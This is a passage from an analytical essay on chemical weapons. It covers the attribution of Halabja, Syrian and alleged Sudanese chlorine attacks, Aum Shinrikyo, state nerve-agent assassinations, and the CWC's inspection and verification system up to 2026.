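The claim that Iran gassed Halabja is far more serious and has far less evidence behind it. On 23 March 1988, a week after the attack, a US State Department spokesman said there were signs that Iran might also have used chemical shells in the fighting there. According to a Defense Intelligence Agency update from the same day, quoted in The Trench, a cyanide compound had reportedly caused most of the casualties, Iraq had never used this agent, and Iran had "shown interest in it". In later versions of the claim, Iranian gunners mistook fleeing Kurds for Iraqi troops and fired cyanide shells at them. A 1990 Army War College book by Pelletiere, Johnson and a colleague repeated the accusation.

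The case against Iran depended on cyanide having been used at Halabja. Doctors from Médecins sans Frontières, who reached the town about a week after the attack, thought it very likely that cyanide had killed people, partly because victims had turned blue. But Zanders points out that cyanide normally turns victims reddish, while a heavy dose of nerve agent could explain what the doctors saw. Tabun, which Iraq had, can also release cyanide when it breaks down. A Belgian toxicologist who collected six samples in April found no cyanide in them. Three showed signs of a nerve agent, although Zanders warns that the toxicologist is controversial.

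Iran also lacked the means. Cyanide disperses quickly in the open, so to kill thousands of people with it Iran would have needed massed rocket launchers, large stocks near the front and officers with permission to fire. Nothing in the public record suggests that it had built such a force. Survivors described aircraft dropping the gas, and Iranian troops had nearly captured the town the night before.

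Iraqi documents show, about as conclusively as documents can, that Iraq carried out the chemical attack on Halabja. A military intelligence telex from April 1988 refers to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". The files that Brill studied contain no claim that Iran was responsible. The nearest Iranian attack they mention is twenty mustard shells fired at an Iraqi division two weeks later. Palkki, in *Saddam Hussein’s role in the gassing of Halabja*, reports no direct proof that Saddam ordered the attack, but finds that he had made his commanders think gassing Kurds was permissible and even desirable. Even Eisenstadt, who is sceptical of Iran's official story, considers the accusation against Iran long discredited.

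It is less clear why American officials made the claim. Zanders suggests on The Trench that Washington, which was leaning towards Iraq, may have wanted to weaken Iran's moral position or rescue its own embargo resolution. The officials may instead have believed poor intelligence.

### What the two countries can show

Iraq and Iran fought the same war, but they differed in too many ways besides their leaders' beliefs to serve as a controlled comparison. Iraq had foreign money and advisers, a head start of several years and less to fear from retaliation. It was also mostly defending, whereas Iranian infantry would have had to cross any ground their own side contaminated. A secular Iranian government in the same position might have used just as little gas.

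Iran's changes over time are more informative. Khomeini led the country throughout the war and his faith did not change between 1984 and 1987, so belief alone cannot explain why Iran went from making no gas to making tonnes of it. Iraqi attacks and better access to materials explain it more easily. But the Revolutionary Guards and Khomeini faced the same war with the same stocks, and according to both Rafighdoost and Moin, the Guards wanted to use gas when he did not. It therefore mattered who made the decision, whether Khomeini was moved by religion or by fear for Tehran.

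The evidence for technological inevitability is mixed. Competition pushed Iran into a chemical programme even though its leader had reportedly forbidden one, which supports the view that a rival's weapon is hard to ignore. But Iran did not use gas on any large scale, despite five years of provocation. The two cases show that use was not automatic, but they cannot separate culture or religion from other possible causes of Iran's restraint. Iranian records of what Khomeini, Rafsanjani and the Guards said to one another in 1987 and 1988 might identify the cause, but Iran has not opened them to independent historians.

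## Terror against civilians and poisonings as political signals

Rafsanjani feared a gas attack on Tabriz because of what it would do to the people living there, far from the front. Governments have used chemical weapons for two purposes besides winning battles. Some have tried to frighten civilians into fleeing a place or pressing its defenders to surrender. Others have poisoned one person to warn many others. Gas may therefore help considerably in a siege even if it adds little to an army's firepower, and poison used for assassination should be compared with a pistol rather than with artillery.

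### The count of attacks in Syria

President Bashar al-Assad's forces used gas for years in the civil war that began in 2011. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) found at least 336 chemical attacks by all sides. In *Methodology*, Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain that GPPi built its list of reported incidents with local and international partners. It graded accepted reports by strength of evidence, from "credibly substantiated" to "comprehensively confirmed", and rejected 162 others. By May 2020, GPPi had accepted 349 of 519 reports, still about two-thirds.

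GPPi gives percentages for who carried out the 336 attacks and when, and Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria* gives GPPi's figure for chlorine. The numbers in the last column are calculated from these figures.

| | Share of the 336 attacks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| By Assad's forces | 98% | 329 |
| By the Islamic State | 2% | 7 |
| With chlorine | 89% | 299 |
| After the Ghouta attack of August 2013 | 90% | 302 |

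International investigators have attributed far fewer attacks. A joint OPCW–UN team blamed Assad's forces for four, and the OPCW team that took over this work had completed only seven cases by January 2026. The latest took almost two years. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that on 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder, which hit a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita. The gas injured 35 people and affected dozens more.

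GPPi covered many more incidents because it accepted a lower standard of proof. Its list may contain mistakes, and people in rebel-held towns had more reason to report attacks by the government than attacks by the rebels. But most of the attacks came from the air, and the rebels had no air force. Even if the 98% figure is several points too high, the government still carried out the great majority of the attacks.

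### Ghouta and the red line

On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama said that if Assad's government moved or used a lot of chemical weapons, it would cross a "red line" and change his thinking about American intervention. Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to the American government's 1,429.

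UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate previous allegations. They confirmed that the weapon was sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels, who had no known means of making or launching so much sarin. It is hard to see why Assad's forces would have chosen that week for a massacre. Commanders may have stopped worrying because smaller attacks had gone unpunished for so long, or misjudged how many people the rockets would kill.

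Obama prepared air strikes, but after the British parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia proposed an alternative, that Syria give up its chemical weapons. In September the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution calling for "the expeditious destruction" of the programme, as quoted in Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. Syria joined the CWC in October and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Outsiders thought the programme was gone by 2016, SIPRI notes, but the OPCW later showed that Syria had kept using chemical weapons since 2014. Syria had also kept some of its stock.

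The agreement to remove Assad's chemical weapons probably saved many lives, even though it did not end the attacks. Bombing could hardly have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals safely, and after the agreement Assad's forces mostly used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. Critics of Obama say he taught Assad that red lines meant nothing, and GPPi's finding that nine in ten attacks came after Ghouta seems to support them. But that finding is based on the number of attacks, not victims, and Ghouta probably killed more people than all the other gas attacks of the war combined.

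Chlorine suited a government that wanted to keep using gas without provoking a war with the United States. Every country needs chlorine to treat water, so nobody could demand that Syria give up all of it. Each attack killed few people, and many killed none, so foreign governments could overlook them more easily. Assad seems to have worked out roughly how much the rest of the world would tolerate.

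Assad sometimes misjudged how foreign governments would respond. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people, and President Donald Trump ordered a cruise missile strike on the air base it had come from. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, the last rebel stronghold in Ghouta, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites connected with the chemical weapons programme. Reports of attacks became rare after that, though the OPCW is still investigating one from May 2019. The air strikes may have helped, but Assad had also retaken most of the besieged towns by then and had fewer targets left.

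### Gas in the sieges

Assad's army was short of infantry it could trust to fight from house to house, so it surrounded rebel towns, cut off food and medicine, and bombed hospitals and markets. Eventually it offered to bus the fighters, and anyone else who wanted to leave, to the rebel-held north.

Schneider and Lütkefend see the gas attacks as part of this strategy, which they call "punitive counterinsurgency". An army fighting rebels usually tries to separate them from the population by protecting or winning over civilians. A punitive campaign makes civilians suffer for living among the rebels until the civilians leave or turn against the rebels. GPPi describes the chemical attacks as closely tied to the conventional ones in supply, operations and strategy. Schneider made the same argument to Al Bawaba, whose article *The Assad Regime Used Toxic Gas Over 300 Times* describes millions of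 Syrians having to think about gas whenever they heard an aircraft or artillery.

Gas gave the besiegers a way to reach civilians sheltering in cellars, which protect against most shells. After a gas attack, residents have to choose between sheltering from bombs below ground and sheltering from gas above it. Even a weak attack makes that choice harder, so the death toll is a poor measure of its effect.

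Human Rights Watch documented at least eight chlorine attacks during the last month of the battle for eastern Aleppo, in late 2016, in districts that government troops were about to enter. The attacks moved with the front line, which suggests they were planned. In Douma, the rebel group that held the town had been refusing to leave, but it agreed to go the day after the gas attack on the evening of 7 April 2018.

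### What Assad's forces gained

Douma is the best evidence that gas worked, but it shows only that the surrender followed the attack. The army had besieged the area for about five years and bombed it intensively since February, and the other rebel groups in Ghouta had already agreed to leave. Even without gas, Douma would almost certainly have fallen within weeks. Gas may have shortened the siege by those weeks and spared the army heavy losses in an assault.

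Gas caused a tiny part of the killing in the Syrian war. The UN human rights office estimates that more than 300,000 civilians died in the war's first ten years. Even 2,000 gas deaths, a generous figure, would be less than 1% of that. Hunger and conventional bombs emptied most of the towns, and the Russian air force, which arrived in 2015, changed the course of the war far more than chlorine did.

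Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British chemical warfare officer who collected samples in Syria, rates gas much more highly. He told The National (2026) that Assad "stayed in power for 11 years using industrial amounts of chlorine". But Assad also had Russian aircraft, Iranian money and Lebanese militiamen, so his survival is weak evidence of what any single weapon achieved. De Bretton-Gordon's claim that gas is especially effective against civilians in confined spaces is stronger, because it does not depend on who won the war.

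Chlorine was cheap, though, the helicopters were already flying, and people in cellars could not retaliate with gas. The foreign air strikes of 2017 and 2018 did limited damage, and the OPCW did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Gas could therefore seem worth using even if it helped only a little. This supports Devereaux's view that gas appeals to armies with poor alternatives, but it also supports Price, because fear of another reaction like the one to Ghouta apparently kept Assad's forces from using sarin most of the time.

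When Assad's rule collapsed in under two weeks at the end of 2024, no investigator confirmed any use of gas. His army was dissolving and may not have been able to organise an attack. Even so, his government had gassed its citizens for years and still had undeclared weapons, and desperation alone did not lead it to make any known final attempt to use them.

### The allegations in Sudan

Assad still looked like a success in the summer of 2024, when the Sudanese army allegedly began its own chlorine programme. Sudan's civil war had started in April 2023, when the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began fighting each other. The RSF took most of the capital, Khartoum, and the army could not drive them out.

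*Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the Biden administration first accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons when it sanctioned Burhan in January 2025, but published no evidence. That April, the Trump administration formally determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. The resulting sanctions, which restrict American exports and government credit, took effect in June. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States added limits on Sudan's state-owned airlines in July 2026.

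Public evidence followed in October 2025, when the broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 5 and 13 September 2024, while the army was trying to retake the refinery from the RSF. France 24 traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, which said the Sudanese importer had promised to use it only for drinking water. Kimball points out that only the army had the aircraft for such an attack.

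Two American newspapers published much larger investigations on 5 September 2026, based on military documents, videos and intercepted messages. *Sudan army chemical weapons*, Stephen N R's summary for the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, describes a secret programme that had produced nearly 300 chlorine weapons by October 2024. According to one message, the army had used 106 of them. According to another, Burhan gave an order to "remove all traces" after the American sanctions. Specialists hired by the *Washington Post* found no sign that anyone had tampered with the main images they checked.

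The *Post* got the files from Middle Eastern security officials, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Several governments in the region have taken sides in the war, so whoever leaked the files probably wanted to hurt the army. Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny, and both Gulf News and The National are Emirati papers. Even so, more than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts told the *Post* that the files looked credible, though they said proof would require access to the sites and witnesses.

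In a separate inquiry, former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese in Nairobi and wrote a report, which Euronews' *Investigation finds evidence of possible chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) made public on 9 September. Two of the eight, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects and strange smells. About 20 workers then had trouble breathing. The investigators found these accounts credible and consistent, but could not identify the substance or rule out other explanations. The refinery clinic's records, if they survive, could show when the workers fell ill and with what.

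Experts who looked at the leaked material were more confident that the weapons existed than that they had been used. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that the material looked "on the surface like a chemical weapons programme", and noted that making such munitions would itself violate the CWC. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, agreed that it could be a programme but saw too little evidence to tell whether the army had used the weapons. A few days later, Harding quoted other former investigators who were more willing to believe that it had.

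### Sudan's answer and the OPCW's position

Sudan denies all the allegations. Its national committee reported in July 2026 that it had found no material, technical or documentary evidence at the places it examined. The army controls the government that appointed the committee, so this finding is weak evidence in the army's favor. The American ambassador to the OPCW, Nicole Shampaine, said such domestic bodies could not replace independent verification.

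Some of Sudan's complaints are more reasonable. allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* reports the government's complaint that the United States imposed sanctions without presenting evidence or using the CWC's procedures. Sudan also says it invited American experts to investigate in Sudan and received no reply. In July it told reporters that its committee was never meant to replace the international procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). At the CWC's annual conference that November, Sudan repeated its commitment to the treaty but did not invite inspectors, according to its statement as reported in allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

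The OPCW has not established that anyone used chemical weapons in Sudan or that the army has any, and it has not investigated on the ground. In March 2026 its then director-general told its Executive Council that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further work and had no authority to act on his own initiative. By September several countries had formally asked Sudan for an explanation. On 23 November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help in examining the reports, and asked any government with information to share it, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported.

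No CWC member is known to have demanded a short-notice inspection, which Sudan would have no right simply to refuse. The United States apparently prefers that Sudan admit to having the weapons. Its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) called on Sudan to declare its factories and munitions so that inspectors could verify their destruction. An inspection after two years and an order to remove all traces might find nothing, and Sudan would then present that as proof of its innocence. This may make governments reluctant to request one.

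In the same statement, the United States threatened Sudan's seat on the Executive Council, which is considering the case against Sudan. On 24 November the members chose other African countries for the term that starts in May 2027. Rwanda, which nobody has accused of using gas, lost its seat at the same time, so Sudan's exclusion may not be the penalty it appears to be.

If the allegations are true, the army used chlorine for much the same reason as Assad's forces, to drive fighters out of positions it could not storm. It seems to have gained little, since it recaptured the refinery only in January 2025, four months after the alleged attacks there.

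### Aum Shinrikyo

Non-state groups have found gas harder to use than states have. The most ambitious was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and meant to help bring it about. Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth reach $1 billion, though much of that was in property. It recruited chemists, doctors and engineers from good universities, owned companies that could buy supplies without attracting attention, and built its own chemical plant. Its chemical programme is often said to have cost about $30 million.

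In June 1994 the cult released sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule against it in a land dispute. Seven people died soon afterwards, and an eighth died in 2008. On 20 March 1995, when Asahara expected a police raid, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains in the morning rush hour.

Published death tolls for the Tokyo attack range from 12 to 14. Prosecutors charged the cult with 12 killings, and the authorities later recognised a thirteenth victim. The total is 14 if it includes a woman who was left severely disabled and died of her injuries in March 2020. About 5,500 people went to hospital, but only around 1,000 showed clear signs of poisoning.

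This was a small result for so much money and talent. Ten years later, four men with homemade bombs killed 52 people on London's transport system, and the official British account put the cost of the whole plot at less than £8,000. By that comparison, sarin was a worse choice than homemade bombs for a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

Aum did much better at causing fear. More than 4,000 people with no measurable poisoning went to hospital, and governments around the world began preparing for chemical terrorism. But the attack did not stop the police, who raided the cult's buildings two days later. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

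Aum's money and its scientists' degrees could not make up for their lack of experience. The scientists were young, worked in secret and answered to a leader who wanted quick results and did not welcome bad news. Their plant never worked as planned, and when Asahara wanted an attack at short notice, they had only a small, poor-quality batch and a crude way of releasing it. A government can keep a team together for years, let it fail and try again, and train separate units to use the nerve agents it makes. Horowitz's point that money cannot buy organisation applies even more strongly to a group that has to hide.

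### The Islamic State

The Islamic State did not have to hide in the same way, because from 2014 it ruled a large part of Iraq and Syria. Its territory included Mosul, with its university laboratories, and it employed a few men who had worked on Saddam Hussein's weapons. Even so, its chemical weapons were limited to chlorine and a crude mustard agent. GPPi attributes 2% of the chemical attacks in Syria to the group, or about seven attacks, but the group used gas more often in Iraq.

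Islamic State's chemical attacks injured far more people than they killed. The OPCW found that the group had fired mustard shells at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015, affecting at least eleven people. In March 2016 the group shelled the Iraqi town of Taza, where hundreds needed treatment but only a few died, including a small child. American air strikes and raids killed or captured some of its specialists, which made it harder for the group to learn from its mistakes.

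The Islamic State filmed its own beheadings, so moral disapproval was not holding it back, and it faced little danger of retaliation in kind. It still relied on rifles, car bombs and suicide attackers, which is fairly good evidence that gas was less useful to it. Most other armed groups have never used gas, although some have supporters whom it might disgust.

### Four poisonings

Assassins need less skill, because they only have to deliver a tiny amount of poison to one person. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in a departure hall at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died before he reached hospital. The women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank, and Malaysia eventually freed them both. The North Koreans suspected of directing them had flown out the same day. North Korea blamed a heart attack and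 would not confirm the dead man's identity.

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury after exposure to a Novichok agent. Both survived. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner gave her a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, two of whom told Russian television that they were tourists who had come to see the cathedral. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats.

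Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of President Vladimir Putin, fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. The pilot made an emergency landing, and Russian doctors said they found no poison. Two days after he fell ill, Navalny was flown to Berlin. A German military laboratory identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the finding.

Navalny returned to Russia, where the authorities arrested him at the airport. He died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Russian officials said the causes were natural. On 14 February 2026 the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national investigations, using samples from his body, had found that he was poisoned with epibatidine, a lethal toxin first found in a South American frog. They held Russia responsible because he had died in its custody.

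The five governments sent their statement to the OPCW. Its director-general replied that the CWC covers such a poison whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He did not say whether the finding was correct, and told the Council that the matter was for its members. Russia sent the OPCW several diplomatic notes in response. The five governments' shared conclusion, drawn from physical samples, is substantial evidence of poisoning, but no international body has tested that conclusion.

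### Why a forbidden poison can send a message

A gun would have been more reliable than poison against Kim or Skripal, and Russia had many other ways to arrange Navalny's death in prison. One explanation is that the attackers chose poison to send a message to defectors, exiles and opponents. Nerve agents are hard to make and few states have them, so finding one narrows the list of suspects much more than finding a bullet does, and other potential targets can guess who was responsible.

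The taboo against chemical weapons strengthens the message a poisoning sends, because a threat is more believable when the sender accepts harm to itself by carrying it out. Shooting a traitor abroad causes a diplomatic quarrel, but using a nerve agent there also breaks one of the most widely accepted rules in international law. A government that does it anyway shows that it cares more about reaching its enemies than about its reputation.

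A British public inquiry into Dawn Sturgess's death concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorised the Salisbury attack, and that it was meant as a public demonstration that Russia would act decisively in its own interests, not just as revenge on Skripal. The inquiry had access to secret intelligence, which gives its opinion some weight. But it had no access to the people who gave the order, so its account of their motives is an inference.

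This use of chemical weapons fits Price's theory awkwardly, because the taboo discourages most states from using them but makes them more attractive to a few that want to shock. Such signals also depend on being rare. If governments poisoned their opponents with nerve agents every month, each case would attract less attention and be weaker evidence of the government's determination.

### The case for secrecy

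The rival view is that the poisoners hoped nobody would notice. A small amount of an unusual poison can make a murder look like a natural death, which a bullet wound would not. On this view, the killers chose rare agents because ordinary hospitals do not test for them, and the poisonings became famous because the plan failed.

| Victim | Evidence for a signal | Evidence for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
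| Kim Jong Nam, 2017 | A killing in a busy airport full of cameras | The death at first looked like a sudden illness |
| Sergei Skripal, 2018 | An agent closely associated with Russia | The suspects used false names and left the same day |
| Alexei Navalny, 2020 | A Novichok agent again, after Salisbury had made the group famous | He fell ill on a plane, far from a specialist laboratory |
| Alexei Navalny, 2024 | A death in the state's own custody | Governments announced the toxin only two years later |

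The 2020 attack on Navalny is the best evidence that a poisoning was meant to stay secret. That December, Navalny pretended to be a senior official and telephoned a man whom investigative journalists had linked to the attack. The man said he had been sent to clean Navalny's clothes, and that Navalny might have died if his plane had stayed in the air longer. Russia's security service called the recording a fake. If it is genuine, someone went to considerable trouble to remove the evidence that would have made the attack an unmistakable signal.

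Navalny's death in 2024 was also a poor signal if the poison was meant to send the message, because hardly anyone could have known about the poison for two years. But Putin's opponents blamed him without needing laboratory evidence, and the death of a healthy-looking man of 47 in a remote prison frightened people whatever the cause.

A wish for secrecy explains the Kuala Lumpur killing less well, because an assassin who wanted the death to go unnoticed would be unlikely to choose a crowded departure hall. North Korea may have assumed that Malaysian doctors would find nothing, or an airport may have been the only place where its agents could be sure of getting near Kim Jong Nam. The planners of the Salisbury poisoning may also have underestimated British laboratories, although Britain's main chemical defence centre is only a few miles away.

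### What denial can tell us

North Korea and Russia denied all of these attacks. Both theories predict a denial, so the denials do not help to choose between secrecy and signalling. A government that wants to send a message can still deny an attack, because a denial gives friendly governments an excuse to do nothing and avoids admitting a breach of the CWC, while exiles and opponents draw their own conclusions.

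The quality of a denial might be more informative. A careful false explanation, prepared in advance, suggests that the killers meant to hide. The story about the cathedral was so implausible that many people took it as mockery, which would suit a government that wanted people to know it was responsible. But the story could equally have been a clumsy improvisation after British police published the suspects' photographs.

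The planners may also have been content whether or not anyone detected the poison. It would remove an enemy without consequences for them if it went unnoticed, and if it was discovered, it would frighten their other enemies and they could still deny involvement. This would explain why the same operations involved both precautions and carelessness. The explanation is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it, and only the orders or testimony from someone who received them could show what the planners wanted.

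People in a besieged town usually know whose helicopter was overhead, so a gas attack frightens them even if the government denies it. Assad's denials were meant for foreign governments, including allies such as Russia that had to defend him at the UN.

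## Why the ability to make chemical weapons persists

Destroying a stockpile leaves the chemists, factories and published research in place. Assad's forces continued to use gas after Syria handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. They were able to partly because they had held back some weapons and partly because chlorine is an ordinary industrial product.

### The end of the declared stockpiles

Eight members of the CWC declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. South Korea asked the OPCW not to name it, but Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* names it. According to OPCW (2025), the eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together well over 90% of the total.

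The treaty originally required members to destroy their most dangerous weapons by April 2007, but the OPCW extended the deadline for nearly all of them. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed a final rocket filled with sarin. VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported that the American effort took more than 30 years. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, says that protecting people and the environment made the work much harder and more expensive than governments had expected. OPCW teams carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants.

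Members also declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. Many old munitions are still in the ground. At the end of 2024, about 35,000 of the weapons that China says Japan abandoned on its territory were awaiting destruction. Such munitions endanger anyone who digs them up, but an army could hardly rely on them.

Four countries remain outside the treaty. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The OPCW has no right to inspect them, though members may not sell them the chemicals that the treaty classes as most dangerous. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a Washington think-tank brief from around 2020, calls North Korea the "glaring exception" to the disappearance of industrial chemical weapons programmes. Since none of these countries has to declare anything,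 outsiders depend largely on intelligence estimates, and Poor Toulabi's work on older lists of suspected programmes shows how unreliable such estimates can be.

### Knowledge, industry and defensive research

Scientists published much of the basic chemistry of these agents decades ago, and no treaty can withdraw it. The CWC instead requires each member to make it a crime for people under its authority to develop or use chemical weapons. Such a law lets police arrest people who are making a weapon before they use it. NTI counts 128 members with laws that support the treaty, which leaves 65 without them.

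Civilian factories are harder to deal with because some of the equipment and ingredients used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines can also be used to make weapons. The CWC sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Every member has to declare the relevant chemicals and factories each year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Inspectors visit some of the factories to check the declarations.

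| | What it covers | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents such as sarin and VX, and close ingredients with hardly any peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Other toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry does not make in large quantities | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, some of which armies once used as weapons | 10 |
| Other plants | Factories making certain unlisted chemicals | 137 |

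These 200 inspections cover only a sample of the world's chemical industry. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that China had its 500th industry inspection in 2024, or fewer than twenty a year since the treaty came into force. Inspectors on routine visits also go only to sites a government has declared, so a government that wants to cheat can leave a factory off its list.

The schedules can fall behind too. Members added some of the Novichok agents only after the attack on Skripal. CSIS warns that chemists have created more than 100 million new substances since governments drew up the schedules, though hardly any would make a usable weapon. The CWC's ban also covers unlisted chemicals, but inspectors are much less likely to find a chemical they are not looking for.

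Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and CSIS considers it too common to control. An inspector visiting the Indian company whose chlorine was allegedly used in Sudan would have seen nothing illegal.

Defensive research preserves knowledge and small amounts of real agent. A laboratory needs nerve agent to test whether a mask or an antidote works, so the CWC lets each member hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Countries withdrew almost three tonnes from their stockpiles for permitted uses before destroying the rest. One tonne, though far more than an assassin needs, is little for an army, since Iraq used about 740 tons of sarin and tabun against Iran.

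Members must declare the laboratories that make these chemicals and report each year on their defensive programmes. Britain also publishes details of its inspections and licences in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Such reports help show that a programme is as small as a government says it is. But people who study how to protect soldiers from an agent inevitably learn a good deal that would help them make it.

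### Looking for what a government has hidden

The treaty's main answer to hidden weapons is the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that any member can demand. It can cover any site in another member state, "declared or undeclared" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies). *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) puts the vote needed to block an inspection at three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, so the accused government and a few allies cannot stop one. Trapp is a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the OPCW.

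Members still avoid using their power to request an inspection of another member, and the OPCW received no such requests in 2024. A government that makes a request risks the inspectors finding nothing, which may have deterred governments in the case of Sudan. It would also have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused state could demand an inspection in return.

Members can also ask the OPCW to investigate an alleged chemical attack. No member made a formal request in 2024, despite many allegations. The OPCW has mostly used looser arrangements, such as its fact-finding mission in Syria and the technical visit to Ukraine that examined the Illinka grenade. These are easier to set up, but they depend more on the host government's cooperation.

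Even good evidence does not automatically lead to a penalty. Trapp explains that the OPCW's staff establish the facts, while the Executive Council decides whether a member has broken the treaty, normally by a two-thirds majority. The members can then suspend the offender's rights, recommend joint measures against it or take the case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In Trapp's view, the system handled lesser failings well until the attacks in Syria and Salisbury divided the members.

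### Syria's undeclared weapons

When Syria joined the CWC in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reports. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it listed, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it gave up. But the inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in Syria's account. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they had raised 26 problems since 2014 and that only seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

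In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Assad's government 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the open problems. The government did none of this, and the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights the following April. For about ten years, the OPCW could tell that the declaration was wrong but could not find the missing weapons.

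That changed after Assad fell in December 2024. According to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), the new government handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and helped arrange 32 visits by inspectors. The OPCW has information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 that Assad declared, and OPCW (2026) describes plans for a complete inventory of the old programme.

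The search has been slow and sometimes dangerous. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites soon after Assad fled, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. The inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran began, and could not return for several weeks. Meanwhile, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army opened an investigation, but the OPCW had still not received its findings in May.

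That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in coastal and central Syria. The Emirati radio station Hit 96.7 reports that they found more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the weapons included rockets of the type used at Ghouta and bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun.

Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, two storage sites, an ingredient for nerve agents and empty munitions. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for Syria's state news agency, writes that the OPCW's director-general, Dallafior, told the CWC's annual conference on 24 November that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW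 had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. Dallafior added that in early November a team had found what seemed to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

The 42 bombs belonged to the treaty's category three, which covers unfilled munitions and other equipment (Al-Monitor, 2026). They could not have poisoned anyone as they were, but an air force that had kept them and some of the ingredients for sarin was closer to a new attack than one that had to start again.

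Russia does not accept that the finds prove Assad's guilt. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting on 3 September, records Russia's argument that armed groups controlled much of Syria during the war and that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons. This argument is reasonable for a stray barrel of chemicals but much weaker for aerial bombs, since the rebels had no air force. Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming Assad, but OPCW inspectors took part in the search and checked the weapons.

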